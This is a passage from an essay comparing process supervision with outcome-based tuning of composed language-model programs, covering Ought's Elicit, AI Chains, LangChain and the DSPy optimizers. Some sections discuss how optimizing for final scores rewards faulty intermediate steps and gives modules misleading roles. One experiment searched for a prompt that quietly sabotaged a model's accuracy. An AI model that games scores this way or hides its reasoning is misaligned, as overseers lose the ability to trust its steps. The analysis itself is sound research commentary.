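The QASPER result is the most encouraging of the three. The developers had not designed the program for these papers and changed only its demonstrations, which they took from QASPER, yet the methods ranked in the same order as on adherence. This makes it less likely that the developers had merely fitted their program to the quirks of medical trials.

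### Supervising with the answers in hand

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* relies heavily on tasks like thirty-year forecasts, for which correct answers arrive too late to be useful. Reppert and colleagues, by contrast, always had the correct answers, and used them to choose which traces to read, check whether a repair had worked, and compare versions of the program.

This is a form of outcome-based optimization, with a developer in place of the training algorithm. She tries changes and keeps those that raise final accuracy. Pruning was a sensible, readable operation, but the best program left it out because it didn't raise accuracy. Nobody needed to fix an obvious error in the arms branch.

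Most of this workflow depends on having the answers. Suppose a developer is building a program to forecast the effects of a pension reform over thirty years. She can write and run the decomposition, but she can't score the forecasts, so she doesn't know which are wrong or which traces to open. A program that makes hundreds of calls has too many steps for her to read them all. If she changes a step, she has only her own judgement of whether the reasoning improved.

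Reppert and colleagues listed four purposes for checking steps: improving the decomposition, catching errors while the program runs, deciding whether to trust a finished answer, and producing a signal for training a model. They acknowledged that their own experiments served only the first. They also noted that a supervisor who lacks the correct answer can judge a process only "by its own logic and consistency", which they never had to do themselves.

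They could make several replies. It makes sense to try a new method first on tasks where people can measure whether it works, which they can't soon do with thirty-year forecasts. Accuracy against careful human answers is harder to game than a user's rating. A developer who makes a few dozen deliberate changes also applies far less optimization pressure than a training run that adjusts billions of weights, and she can still describe each part's job in a sentence. Finally, the developers fixed individual steps, and measured both whether the selection step found the right paragraphs and whether the whole program gave the right answer.

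The last reply is probably the strongest. A step that reliably finds relevant paragraphs is still useful in a program whose final answers nobody can check. But it doesn't help with the steps that matter most in a forecast, such as weighing conflicting considerations, which may also lack a gold standard.

Reppert and colleagues could have asked one group of developers to improve a program by reading traces alone, with the gold answers hidden, while another group used the full workflow. Comparing the two programs' scores would have shown how much a person can improve reasoning just by inspecting it. The azithromycin example suggests that developers could find at least some errors this way, since they don't need the correct answer to notice that identical bottles are hard to tell apart. Reppert and colleagues didn't run this experiment, so their results show that decomposed programs could beat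 simpler ones in 2022, but leave open whether reading the steps can replace knowing the answers.

### What automation would take

Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision had a temporary lead over outcome-based training when they wrote, because models were so weak that complex tasks needed several calls. They expected outcome-based training to perform better eventually, unless process supervision got infrastructure that could scale. They thought better models would also help process supervision, by carrying out the individual steps more reliably.

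They hoped that language models would in time run the whole workflow, writing the decompositions, diagnosing errors and rewriting the programs. They thought this would require:

- faster iteration, so that programmers could improve a decomposition many times a day;
- more complex decompositions, since most existing ones were simple even when they made hundreds of calls;
- better tools for getting from a wrong result to its cause and a possible fix;
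- access to those tools for language models, so that models could learn to diagnose and repair programs;
- less separation between designing a program and running it, so that a model could decompose and debug in the middle of a task;
- lower costs, partly through distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the results of a more expensive process.

Some of these would work against the purpose of the plan. If a developer distils a whole program into one model that gives the answer directly, she saves money but loses the intermediate steps. Automatic repair also optimizes harder for the final score, because a person might try a few dozen changes, while software can try thousands and keep whichever ones score best. DSPy, a library for tuning composed programs automatically, later made this easy. "Iterated Decomposition" expresses the hope that people could still understand "in principle"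 how models solved complex tasks, even with machines doing almost all of the decomposition and supervision.

### From non-profit project to company

Ought first considered funding Elicit with donations. In *AMA Ought*, an online question session, it described collecting donations from individual researchers and raised the possibility of more commercial spin-off products. In September 2023 it instead spun off the whole project. Three board members with no financial interest in the new company, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, approved the sale of Ought's intellectual property after an independent valuation. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and may resume work if the company returns profits to its investors. Ought still solicits donations on its website, which lists the release of ICE among its latest updates.

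Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users at the spin-off and 400,000 by February 2025, when it raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation. It planned to expand beyond academic research, arguing that AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to make good decisions during the change.

The same month, Elicit launched a product for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question. The program searches for papers, screens them against criteria, extracts data from those that pass, and helps write a report. These stages are nearly the same as those in Stuhlmüller and Byun's example about iron supplements. Elicit's developers fixed them in advance. Elicit advertised that users of its automated reports could understand and edit every intermediate step.

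When those users check why the program rejected a paper, they are supervising a step while the program runs, without the correct final answer to compare it with. Ought's experiments left out this kind of supervision. In a test of Elicit on 58 published reviews, the program kept 93.6% of the relevant papers, and half of its wrongful rejections came from badly written screening criteria. Supervision helps here because a user can read the criteria before screening starts and fix them in one place, instead of looking for mistakes in thousands of separate decisions.

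By May 2026, Elicit was reporting that it kept 97% of relevant papers at the abstract stage and extracted methods, participants and interventions with 96% accuracy. Its earlier extraction figure was 94%, but a language model had graded that test against 128 gold answers, and Elicit had found that such grading agreed with human checks only 89% of the time. A difference of a few points may therefore not mean much.

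Outside evaluations have mostly been less flattering:

- *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, on glaucoma research, rated 51.4% of Elicit's 1,274 answers as accurate and another 13.7% as correct but too vague. A rival called ChatPDF got 60.3% fully right.
- *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025), on skin conditions, put Elicit at 81.4% and human reviewers at 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.
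- Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found that Elicit did well on simple facts such as study design. On the effects of a treatment, its answers only partly matched the human ones in 95% of cases.
- Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found that Elicit and ChatGPT performed about equally well, with scores between 88.8% and 92.2%.

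These evaluations used different questions and grading rules, and Elicit has changed since, so the differences between their results don't show a trend. The comparison with ChatGPT is the most relevant to Ought's forecast. If a general chatbot extracts data as accurately as a specialised program, the program needs another advantage to be worth using. Elicit's is that it links each extracted value to its source.

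### The model takes over the plan

In December 2025, Elicit (2025) introduced a Research Agent that "breaks down your prompt into a systematic program" and then executes it. The model now writes the decomposition for each question, as Ought had wanted from the start. If a question splits into independent parts, such as several drugs to compare, the agent can give them to up to ten subagents at once. According to Elicit's help page, users can open each subagent's session to see its work, or leave and come back when it's all finished.

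The steps have also grown larger. In August 2026 Elicit described how its agent does better than general-purpose models on difficult questions in drug development. One model writes a complete answer, a second criticises it using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first then revises it. The process is readable, but each step can involve a great deal of unobserved thinking, and Ought's safety argument depended on keeping such thinking short.

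Elicit tested the agent on its own *BioDecisionBench*, a set of 40 tasks based on real decisions. The agent scored 76.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 68.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 66.3%, but in preliminary results it had no advantage without the critique and revision. Language models grade the written answer against a list of considerations it should raise, so an agent could score well by listing the right concerns however it arrived at them, although Elicit describes the benchmark as measuring the research process as well as the quality of answers. Elicit wrote both the benchmark and the guidance for its agent's critic, which probably gave the agent some advantage.

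Elicit has given two different reasons for working this way. In *Elicit and AI Safety*, an undated statement on its website, Elicit repeats Ought's argument almost unchanged. It favours systems made of "bounded components" over large black-box models. It hopes to show users that they can demand transparency, so that other companies and the leading AI developers follow. It bets that demonstrations, regulation and argument will make process-based systems dominant.

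In the May 2026 announcement, Elicit still lists process supervision among its "long-held beliefs", but presents it as a reason to trust its systematic reviews. The product follows PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard that requires reviewers to document their searches and their reasons for excluding papers. In systematic reviewing, at least, the profession demands a visible process whether or not it improves accuracy, which is close to the outside pressure Elicit was betting on.

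In its August launch post for the Research Agent, Elicit promises "process verification" and reasoning that users can follow as it happens, to improve decisions about drugs and trials. The post doesn't mention AI safety. Customers who want an audit trail give the company a reason to keep its steps visible, but they have much less reason to care whether Elicit tunes those steps to raise a benchmark score.

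## Prompt chains, language model cascades and LangChain

Ought's experiments did not include supervision by a person who reads the steps while a program runs and has no correct answer for comparison. Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) had studied something close to this in *AI Chains* more than a year before Ought published its results. Their interface let users run a composed program one step at a time and read and edit each step's output.

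### Chains that users can edit

Wu and colleagues started from a small set of basic operations, such as generating ideas, rewriting a text or classifying it. Each operation was a separate call to the model, and its output became the input of the next. One of their chains made flashcards for an English speaker travelling to Paris. The first step listed types of interaction a traveller might have, the second wrote English sentences for each type, and the third translated them into French. A user who saw "education" in the list could delete it before the model wrote sentences about it. The other chain improved a paragraph of feedback on a presentation. It identified the problems, suggested fixes for each, and merged the suggestions into a new paragraph.

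Twenty employees of a large software company, none of them machine-learning experts, tried both the chain interface and a plain text box for prompting the model. Half worked on flashcards and half on feedback.

| Measure | Text box | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent about how it arrives at its final result" (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Gave the user control (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Helped the user think through the task (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 6.0 |
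| Result matched the goal (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Runs repeated without changing anything | 51% | 36% |
| Edits that refined the model's text | 41% | 77% |

Two judges who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. Participants took about two minutes longer with the chain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the advantage probably came from the plan, which the researchers had written. Four of the ten people making flashcards used the text box only as a translator and had to invent the English sentences themselves. But knowing the plan wasn't enough for one participant, who tried to reproduce the feedback chain in the text box, piled every problem and suggestion into one growing prompt, and ended up "very nervous to edit anything". Nine participants felt freer to make changes with the chain because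 changing one subtask wouldn't have unintended effects on the others.

The transparency ratings record participants' impressions. Participants fixed some bad intermediate results, but the study didn't measure what share of the errors they caught. Although the chains were short, nine participants found them more complex and harder to learn than the text box, and four had trouble seeing how a change would affect the final result. Predicting the effect of a change would presumably be much harder in one of Ought's programs, which could make hundreds of calls.

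Fifteen of the twenty participants suggested changes to the chain itself, and eleven got one of their changes working. A follow-up tool, *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), let users build their own chains by connecting boxes on a screen. In both tools, users could design the decomposition as well as supervise it.

Wu and colleagues wanted transparency and control because a model is less helpful on complex tasks when people can't follow or steer it. This reason for showing users the steps doesn't depend on any view about how dangerous end-to-end training might become.

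### Programs with random strings

A composed program can give a different answer each time it runs, because each call samples its text from a model. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, used this to describe such programs mathematically. They define a cascade as a probabilistic program that includes random variables whose values are strings sampled from a language model. ("Cascade" also names a cost-saving method in which a program tries a cheap model first and calls an expensive one only if the first answer looks unreliable.)

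Their simplest example has three strings: a question $Q$, a thought $T$ and an answer $A$. The model writes a thought after reading the question, then writes an answer after reading both. Many different thoughts could lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_T p(T \mid Q)\, p(A \mid Q, T).$$

Nobody can compute this sum because there are too many possible strings. A common shortcut is to use only one likely thought. Self-consistency instead samples many thoughts with their answers and returns the most common answer.

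To see why this approximates the sum, suppose the program runs $K$ times and produces the pairs $(T_1, A_1), \dots, (T_K, A_K)$. Each thought turns up with probability $p(T \mid Q)$, and each answer then follows with probability $p(A \mid Q, T)$. Ignoring the thoughts and counting the answers therefore gives

$$\frac{\text{number of runs with } A_k = a}{K} \approx \sum_T p(T \mid Q)\, p(a \mid Q, T),$$

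and the approximation improves as $K$ grows. The commonest answer in the sample is an estimate of the most probable answer overall.

The cookie problem from Ought's Primer, whose answer is 6, shows how this can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misreads the problem with probability 0.4 and then answers 12. It also has two sound ways of solving the problem, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, and both give 6. The misreading is the most likely single thought, so a program that uses only that thought answers 12. In 40 samples, about 24 answers should be 6 and 16 should be 12, so the vote gives the correct answer. If the misreading had probability 0.6, voting would choose the wrong answer more reliably than a single sample would. Voting finds the model's most probable answer, and it needs short answers that a program can count, which makes it hard to use on essays.

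The last term is $p(A \mid Q, T)$, so the answering call still receives the question and could produce an answer without using the thought. In selection-inference, which Dohan and colleagues also describe, one call selects some facts and a second infers new facts from that selection, so the second call is less able to bypass the first call's output.

### Verifiers, tools and tuning

Verifiers fit the same form. Dohan and colleagues split the thought into steps $T_1, \dots, T_N$ and give each step a variable $V_t$, which equals 1 if the verifier accepts it. They then ask which answer is probable given that the verifier accepts every step:

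$$p(A \mid Q, V_{1:N}=1) \propto \sum_{T_{1:N}} \left[\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(T_t \mid T_{1:t-1}, Q)\, p(V_t = 1 \mid T_{1:t}, Q)\right] p(A \mid T_{1:N}, Q).$$

Each line of reasoning gets a weight proportional to the probability that the model writes it times the probability that it passes every check. This partly solves a problem from the Primer, where GPT-3 checked four correct steps and the product of its probabilities was only 18%. In the formula above, that number matters only relative to the alternatives. If the model was equally likely to write a rival solution that scored 6%, the first would get $18/(18+6)$, or 75%, of the weight. But a high weight doesn't show that a solution is good, because if every candidate is bad, the least bad one can still get most of the weight.

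Tool use requires even less new machinery. The developer writes the call to a calculator or a browser into the program like any other line. In an arithmetic problem, the model samples an expression $E$, the calculator returns its value $r(E)$, and the model answers after reading both:

$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_E p(E \mid Q)\, p(A \mid Q, E, r(E)).$$

The calculator adds no randomness of its own, because it always returns the same value for the same expression.

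The only experiment in *Language Model Cascades* was a game of twenty questions between two copies of LaMDA, a Google model. One copy was given a concept such as "apple", and the other had to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The program sampled 50 conversations for each concept and solved 29% of the tasks. Dohan and colleagues presented the experiment as preliminary, and their main contribution was the common notation.

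The notation in "Language Model Cascades" was meant to lead to general procedures for tuning a program's parameters and choosing its prompts "based on end-to-end objectives". One method the paper covers, STaR, already worked roughly this way. STaR samples reasoning until it finds some that leads to the known correct answer. If that fails, it gives the model the answer and has it write reasoning to match. It then trains the model on the collected reasoning, which is written in plain language but selected by whether it leads to the correct final answer.

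This kind of tuning belongs toward the outcome end of Ought's spectrum, and a precise description of how the steps combine makes it easier. DSPy later applied such tuning to composed programs in general.

### LangChain, from chains to agents

Harrison Chase released LangChain as a free Python library in October 2022, the same month Ought released ICE. LangChain's *Building applications with LLMs through composability* (2022) sets out three aims: a comprehensive collection of components, a flexible way to combine them into a "chain", and a format for saving and sharing chains. Its reason is that language models alone are often not enough for a powerful application, and become more useful when combined with other sources of computation or knowledge.

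LangChain's first release recreated two existing projects. One was self-ask with search, in which a model breaks a question into follow-up questions and looks up the answers. Its example question was "What is the hometown of the reigning men's U.S. Open champion?", which requires first identifying the champion. The other project handled arithmetic, such as counting the integers from 0 to 99 that are divisible by 8. Ought's Primer covered almost the same techniques in its recipes for subquestions, web search and a Python interpreter.

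Ready-made chains let developers start with about five lines of code. In *LangChain's Second Birthday*, Chase (2024) recalled that by the summer of 2023 developers were telling LangChain that these chains were "too rigid". They also complained about hidden prompts, Chase (2025) wrote in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*. A developer could build a program from named steps without knowing what text the library sent to the model. ICE displayed the text sent to the model, as did *langchain-visualizer*, its adaptation for LangChain.

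The company responded with two more products. LangSmith, which it launched in beta in mid-2023, records what a program does and tests whether changes improve it. Chase traced most failures to model calls that had the wrong context, so developers needed to see what each call received. Reppert and colleagues had reached nearly the same diagnosis at Elicit. LangGraph followed in early 2024. The company promised that it had no hidden prompts, and developers could use it to build anything from a fixed workflow to an agent that chooses its own steps.

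In October 2025 the company rebuilt the original library around what Chase called "the core tool-calling loop", which Ought's Primer had left as an exercise. According to LangChain's migration guide, developers who still wanted the old chains, including the basic one that filled in a template and called a model, had to install a separate package, `langchain-classic`.

Chase attributes the change to better models. For a while models couldn't run reliably in a loop, he told VentureBeat, so developers wrote chains and graphs to get around the problem. His example was AutoGPT, an early agent that had the same basic design as today's best agents but faded quickly because its model wasn't good enough.

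The change also shifted who controls the decomposition. LangChain's developers had chosen the steps in a ready-made chain. LangGraph let application developers choose them, and in the tool-calling loop the model does. Developers can still write a fixed workflow in LangGraph, but the product meant for beginners now starts with an agent. On its blog, *In the Loop*, LangChain accepts that, as a result, traces now document an AI application the way code documents ordinary software.

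The company's newest package, Deep Agents, comes with more of the agent already built. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, calls it a "harness". The term means much the same in this field as "scaffold", which is the code, prompts and tools around a model. In October 2026 he was urging companies to control their own harnesses, according to Observer's *A.I. Agent Architect Harrison Chase Wants Companies to Own Their Intelligence* (2026). By control he mainly meant being able to switch between model suppliers and keep their own data and processes. LangChain sells software that makes switching easier, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

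Some of LangChain's recent products automate work that Ought's developers did by hand. LangSmith Engine looks for problems in an agent's behaviour and tests proposed fixes, which Reppert and colleagues had hoped software would eventually do. LangSmith Fine-Tuning lets developers train models on records of agents' activity. Ought also originally wanted records of small reasoning steps as training data. A developer could train on steps that a person has read and approved, or on every step from runs that ended with a satisfied customer, even if nobody has read those steps.

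### Descent or parallel invention

These tools resemble Ought's, and Reppert and colleagues seem to offer some evidence that they came from Ought. Their table of earlier work on process supervision includes LangChain, ReAct, Demonstrate-Search-Predict (the predecessor of DSPy) and Dust, Stanislas Polu's web service and programming library for building language-model applications. They thank both Chase and Polu in their acknowledgments.

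The table is weak evidence of descent. Only one of its 35 entries, the Primer, is Ought's own. Reppert and colleagues define process supervision broadly, as training or deploying language models in ways that rely on intermediate steps people can understand. Almost any composed program meets that definition, regardless of who wrote it or why. The table even includes STaR, which selects reasoning by whether the final answer is correct.

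The acknowledgments do show contact, but the help they record is feedback that Chase and Polu gave Ought on what to include in the paper. The paper came out in 2023, when LangChain and Dust already existed.

Chase doesn't mention Ought in his account of LangChain's origins. The library was first described as "largely inspired by a few projects seen on Twitter", and Chase later recalled noticing common patterns in what people he met at meetups were building with language models. Some of those people may have read Ought's work, which would make Ought a distant influence, and one of many.

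The case for influence is stronger for *Language Model Cascades*, in which Dohan and colleagues thanked Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought for helpful discussions, a few months before Ought released ICE. They also thanked Wu and Terry, and Wu and colleagues had thanked Dohan in *AI Chains*, so ideas could easily have travelled in any direction among these people. But *AI Chains* appeared six months before Ought's essay on supervising process, and it names a different inspiration, the crowdsourcing workflows that researchers had developed to divide a large job among many online workers. Ought had been studying a similar division of labour since about 2018, so the resemblance could come from a shared interest in how people split up work.

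Paul Christiano, whose scheme Ought was developing, also wrote in 2023 that people seemed to have developed and explored tools like LangChain and AutoGPT several times independently, and that chain of thought had appeared independently more than once within two months of GPT-3's release. He was giving an impression and didn't trace each tool's history. Still, he had been on Ought's board and might have been expected to credit Ought if he saw a direct influence. He was proud that his own writing from 2015 and 2016 had anticipated such agents, but he didn't suggest that their builders had got the idea from him.

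The limits of the technology also make independent invention likely. Models in 2022 could read only a few pages at a time, made arithmetic mistakes and couldn't look anything up. Anyone who wanted a useful application had to divide the text, add a calculator or a search engine, and pass results from one call to the next. Reppert and colleagues themselves noted that researchers in language processing had long built multi-step pipelines. On this evidence, LangChain most likely arose in parallel with Ought's tools. The clearest borrowing is *langchain-visualizer*, which joined two existing libraries.

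The builders' reasons differ more than their programs do. Chase first wrote about powerful applications, then reliability, and most recently independence from model suppliers. Dohan and colleagues argued for cascades because one framework could cover many methods. They mentioned safety in one sentence, about other researchers' proposal to make a system's hidden variables explicit. Ought argued that developers should keep the steps even if a system without them performed better, but none of these builders made that argument. When models became able to choose their own steps, LangChain had little reason to keep fixed chains at the centre of its library.

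## DSPy: pipelines tuned to a final score

In late September 2023, LangChain's code contained 50 strings longer than 1,000 characters, nearly all of them handwritten prompts. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) counted them in *DSPy* to show how people were building composed programs. A developer would reword a prompt until the results looked better, and might have to start again after changing the model or an earlier step. Khattab and colleagues compared this to setting a classifier's weights by hand. They wrote DSPy, a free Python library, to tune prompts automatically.

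A developer who uses DSPy still designs the decomposition. DSPy then picks the wording and worked examples for each step's prompt, usually based on how well the whole program scores. Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned about this kind of end-to-end tuning, but DSPy applies it to programs whose steps remain in plain language.

### Signatures, modules and optimizers

A signature specifies the inputs and outputs of a model call, for example `question -> answer`. DSPy builds a prompt from the field names, so the developer doesn't have to write one. For example, it turns `english_document -> french_translation` into a request for a translation.

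A module carries out a signature in a particular way. `Predict` makes a plain call, `ChainOfThought` has the model write its reasoning first, and `ReAct` runs a loop of reasoning and tool use. The developer can replace one with another by changing a word or two, and she connects them with ordinary Python:

```python
class LookUpAndAnswer(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.search = dspy.Retrieve(k=3)
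        self.reply = dspy.ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        found = self.search(question).passages
        return self.reply(context=found, question=question)
```

This program finds three passages that match the question, then has the model reason about them and answer.

An optimizer takes a program, some training examples and a metric, which is a function that scores a run. It returns the same program with better settings. The settings include each module's instructions, the worked examples in its prompt and, if the developer has access to them, the model's weights. Tuning the program above takes two more lines:

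```python
tuner = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(metric=exact_match)
tuned = tuner.compile(LookUpAndAnswer(), trainset=examples)
```

### Learning from runs that end well

At Elicit, an expert wrote the worked examples that Ought's developers put in their prompts. BootstrapFewShot, DSPy's basic optimizer, takes them from the program's own runs:

1. It runs the whole program on a training question and records the inputs and outputs of every model call.
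2. It applies the metric, which might test whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.
3. If the run fails, it throws the run away. If the run passes, it saves every call as an example for the module that made it.
4. It repeats this until it has enough examples, then adds them to the modules' prompts.

A "teacher" program, perhaps one with a larger model, can do the runs instead of the program being tuned. A common extension builds many sets of examples, tries each on a separate group of questions, and keeps the set that scores best.

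One correct answer can thus supply examples for every step. Khattab and colleagues typically assume that at most the program's final output is labeled, which they consider critical. A developer who adds a step can run the optimizer again without having anyone label that step. A process-based version of the same program would need human demonstrations or feedback for the new step.

### The right country and the wrong director

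Suppose a program has to say which country the director of the 2018 film *Roma* comes from. One call reads search results and names the director, and a second call looks that person up and names the country. The director is Alfonso Cuarón, but the search results don't mention him, so the first call guesses Guillermo del Toro. Del Toro is also Mexican, so the second call answers "Mexico". That matches the label, and BootstrapFewShot saves both calls.

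The prompt for the first step now contains an example in which the search results don't identify the director and the output is a famous name. The false fact probably does little harm, since few later questions will be about *Roma*. The example does more harm by teaching the model to guess when it hasn't found the answer.

How often this happens depends on how easily a wrong step can lead to the right answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the first step is right, and $c$ the probability that the program gives the correct answer after a wrong first step. If a right first step always leads to the correct answer, the share of saved runs with a faulty first step is

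$$\frac{(1-p)\,c}{p + (1-p)\,c}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $c = 0.25$, filtering cuts the share of faulty runs from 20% to about 6%. But with a weak first step ($p = 0.4$) and a yes-or-no question ($c = 0.5$), 43% of the saved runs are faulty. The method works best when the first step is already fairly reliable and a lucky final answer is unlikely.

DSPy's developers encountered this problem. Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023) reported in *DSPy Assertions* that some runs ended correctly despite wrong intermediate outputs, and that these runs produced "wrong demos" for the intermediate steps.

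One of the prompts that Khattab and colleagues published seems to contain a mild case of this. DSPy made the prompt for the step that writes a second search query. In one saved example, the question is about the year the first Twilight novel came out, and the first search has already found the article on the series. The new query asks when "the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels" appeared. It doesn't name Twilight, although the first search also returned a passage on a rival series that fits the same description. The run may have passed because the first search had already found the date. Anyone reading the example could see that the query was poor, but the optimizer doesn't require anyone to read it.

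### What tuning added in 2023

In the headline results of *DSPy*, GPT-3.5 rose from 33% to 82% on school math problems and from 32% to 46% on multi-hop questions, which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Both gains compare a single model call with a tuned program that reasons or searches in steps, so they combine the effects of changing the program and tuning it. The rows below separate these effects. "Random examples" are questions with their final answers, which Khattab and colleagues drew from the training set without tuning.

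| GPT-3.5 program | Math, development set | Multi-hop, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, random examples | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| Program with steps, random examples | 63.0% | 31.2% |
| Same program, bootstrapped examples | 80.3% | 39.6% |
| Several bootstrapped copies combined | 88.3% | 45.6% |

The 82% is the last math program's score on the test set, while the 33% comes from the development set. The 45.6% comes from half of the multi-hop test questions, because running all of them would have cost too much.

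On math, having the model reason before answering added 30 points, and tuning then added another 17. Until the optimizer supplied examples, a program that searched Wikipedia twice did no better on the multi-hop questions than a single call with no search. Tuning may thus have made some decompositions look worthwhile that a developer would otherwise have dropped. It took only minutes or tens of minutes. On the math test set, bootstrapped reasoning scored 72.9%, about the same as the 72.4% for human-written reasoning.

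The single-call math program shows how tuning can change what a part does. Its signature, `question -> answer`, had no field for reasoning. Two rounds of bootstrapping raised its development score to 64.7%, and when Khattab and colleagues looked at the prompts, they found the model reasoning inside the `answer` field. The metric used only the last number in that field, so runs that reasoned first could pass, and the optimizer saved them as examples. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that joint tuning would leave parts with misleading names, and this is a small example. Here the change was harmless and visible to anyone who opened the prompt.

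### Tuning instructions as well as examples

MIPRO, a later optimizer, also tunes the written instructions for each step. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) assume that developers have no labels or metrics for intermediate steps. MIPRO first collects examples from runs whose final output scores well, in which case the researchers "assume the trace to be correct". A language model then reads summaries of the data and the program's code and proposes several instructions for each step.

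Each trial gives one score for the whole program, so it is hard to tell how much each module contributed. Trying every combination would take too many runs. MIPRO tests some combinations on small batches of questions and fits a statistical model to predict which others are likely to score well. It tests those next, and periodically scores the best combinations so far on the full training set.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. It raised accuracy on the multi-hop task from 36.1% to 46.4%, though bootstrapped examples alone reached 45.8%. Instructions mattered more in a version of the task with special rules for formatting different kinds of answer, where the untuned program scored 6%, bootstrapped examples 10.4% and MIPRO 23.3%. On heart disease diagnosis, MIPRO scored 74.2%, below the 79.2% from bootstrapped examples alone.

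In *LangProBe* (2025), Tan, Agrawal and colleagues called composing programs and tuning them automatically "a mainstream paradigm". They tested more than 2,000 combinations of tasks, programs, optimizers and models. With tuned programs, GPT-4o mini scored about 12% higher than the larger GPT-4o did on its own, at half the cost. Some multi-step programs did worse than a single call because bad formatting and false statements passed from one module to the next. The optimizers mostly improve the steps they are given, and Tan and colleagues concluded that people still had to choose the decomposition, by judgement or experiment.

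### Reinforcement learning over several modules

The optimizers described so far don't change the model's weights, except for a DSPy option that trains a model on saved examples. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) trained the weights with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. They adapted GRPO, a method for training a model on single calls, to programs with several modules.

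The program runs 12 times on the same question, and the metric gives run $i$ a reward $r_i$. The method then compares each run with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Every model call in run $i$ gets the same value $A_i$. Training makes the text of those calls more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the *Roma* example, suppose that 3 of the 12 runs answer "Mexico" and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each call in a successful run gets about +1.73, including any call that wrongly named del Toro. If another run names Cuarón correctly but its second call gets the country wrong, both calls get −0.58.

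Over thousands of questions, much of this unfairness should average out, because naming the right director leads to a correct answer more often than naming the wrong one. A single lucky run therefore affects reinforcement learning less than it affects a prompt with a handful of examples. However, averaging does not remove a bad step that reliably raises the score.

Ziems and colleagues tested two models, each with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. The average score was 66.3 without tuning, 70.0 with prompts tuned by MIPRO's second version, 71.2 with reinforcement learning, and 73.4 when they tuned the prompts first and then trained the weights. Reinforcement learning took 18.7 hours on two high-end processors, while prompt tuning took 1.4 hours on one. None of these methods supervised individual modules.

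Ziems and colleagues also examined how training changed a program that searches for evidence about a claim. Before training, the search step wrote full questions. Afterwards it wrote strings of keywords, which suited the search engine better. In one case the old query found none of the three relevant documents and the new one found all of them. The note-taking step has a field called `key_facts`, and after training it sometimes used that field to record which facts the search had *not* confirmed. Nobody had asked for this. Training pushed the step toward whatever helped the next search, and in this case the change was arguably also better research practice.

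### GEPA and feedback in words

A single number contains little information about why a run failed, while the trace may make the reason obvious. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built an optimizer that has a language model read the traces. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. GEPA picks one version of the program and one of its modules.
2. It runs that version on three training tasks. A feedback function returns a score for each run and, where possible, an explanation in words.
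3. A language model reads the module's prompt, the traces and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
4. If the new version scores better on the same three tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger set.

GEPA starts each revision from one of the versions that score highest on at least one task, not always from the best version so far. This keeps it from refining a single idea until the budget runs out. At the end, it returns the version with the highest average score.

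GEPA thus automates much of what Ought's developers did by hand at Elicit, and the final score still decides which repairs to keep.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the optimizers on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The untuned programs averaged 45.2, MIPRO's second version 47.8, reinforcement learning 48.9 and GEPA 54.9. GEPA used about 3,900 runs per task on average, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning scored higher on competition mathematics.

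In this comparison, GEPA had more information to learn from than reinforcement learning did. On the multi-hop questions, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that the program had yet to find at each stage, while reinforcement learning used only the reward. GEPA scored 62.3 on that task and reinforcement learning scored 43.3, barely above the untuned program's 42.3. Some of the difference probably comes from the feedback, which is a form of step supervision and was possible because the dataset's creators had recorded which documents each question needs.

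The prompts that GEPA writes are often sensible. For the second search, it replaced a one-line prompt with advice to look for what the first search missed rather than rephrase the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the advice is to search for the region. A person could defend this advice without mentioning the score. Prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so their benefit didn't depend only on one model's quirks.

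But people can read a prompt without being able to predict its effect. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that contained all the information GPT-5 Mini needed but made it fail. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey and the length of the Nile. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A reviewer would probably think the prompt odd, but would hardly guess how much it lowered accuracy. Ordinary tuning, which does not search for harmful prompts, may never produce one like it.

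### Metrics that check the steps

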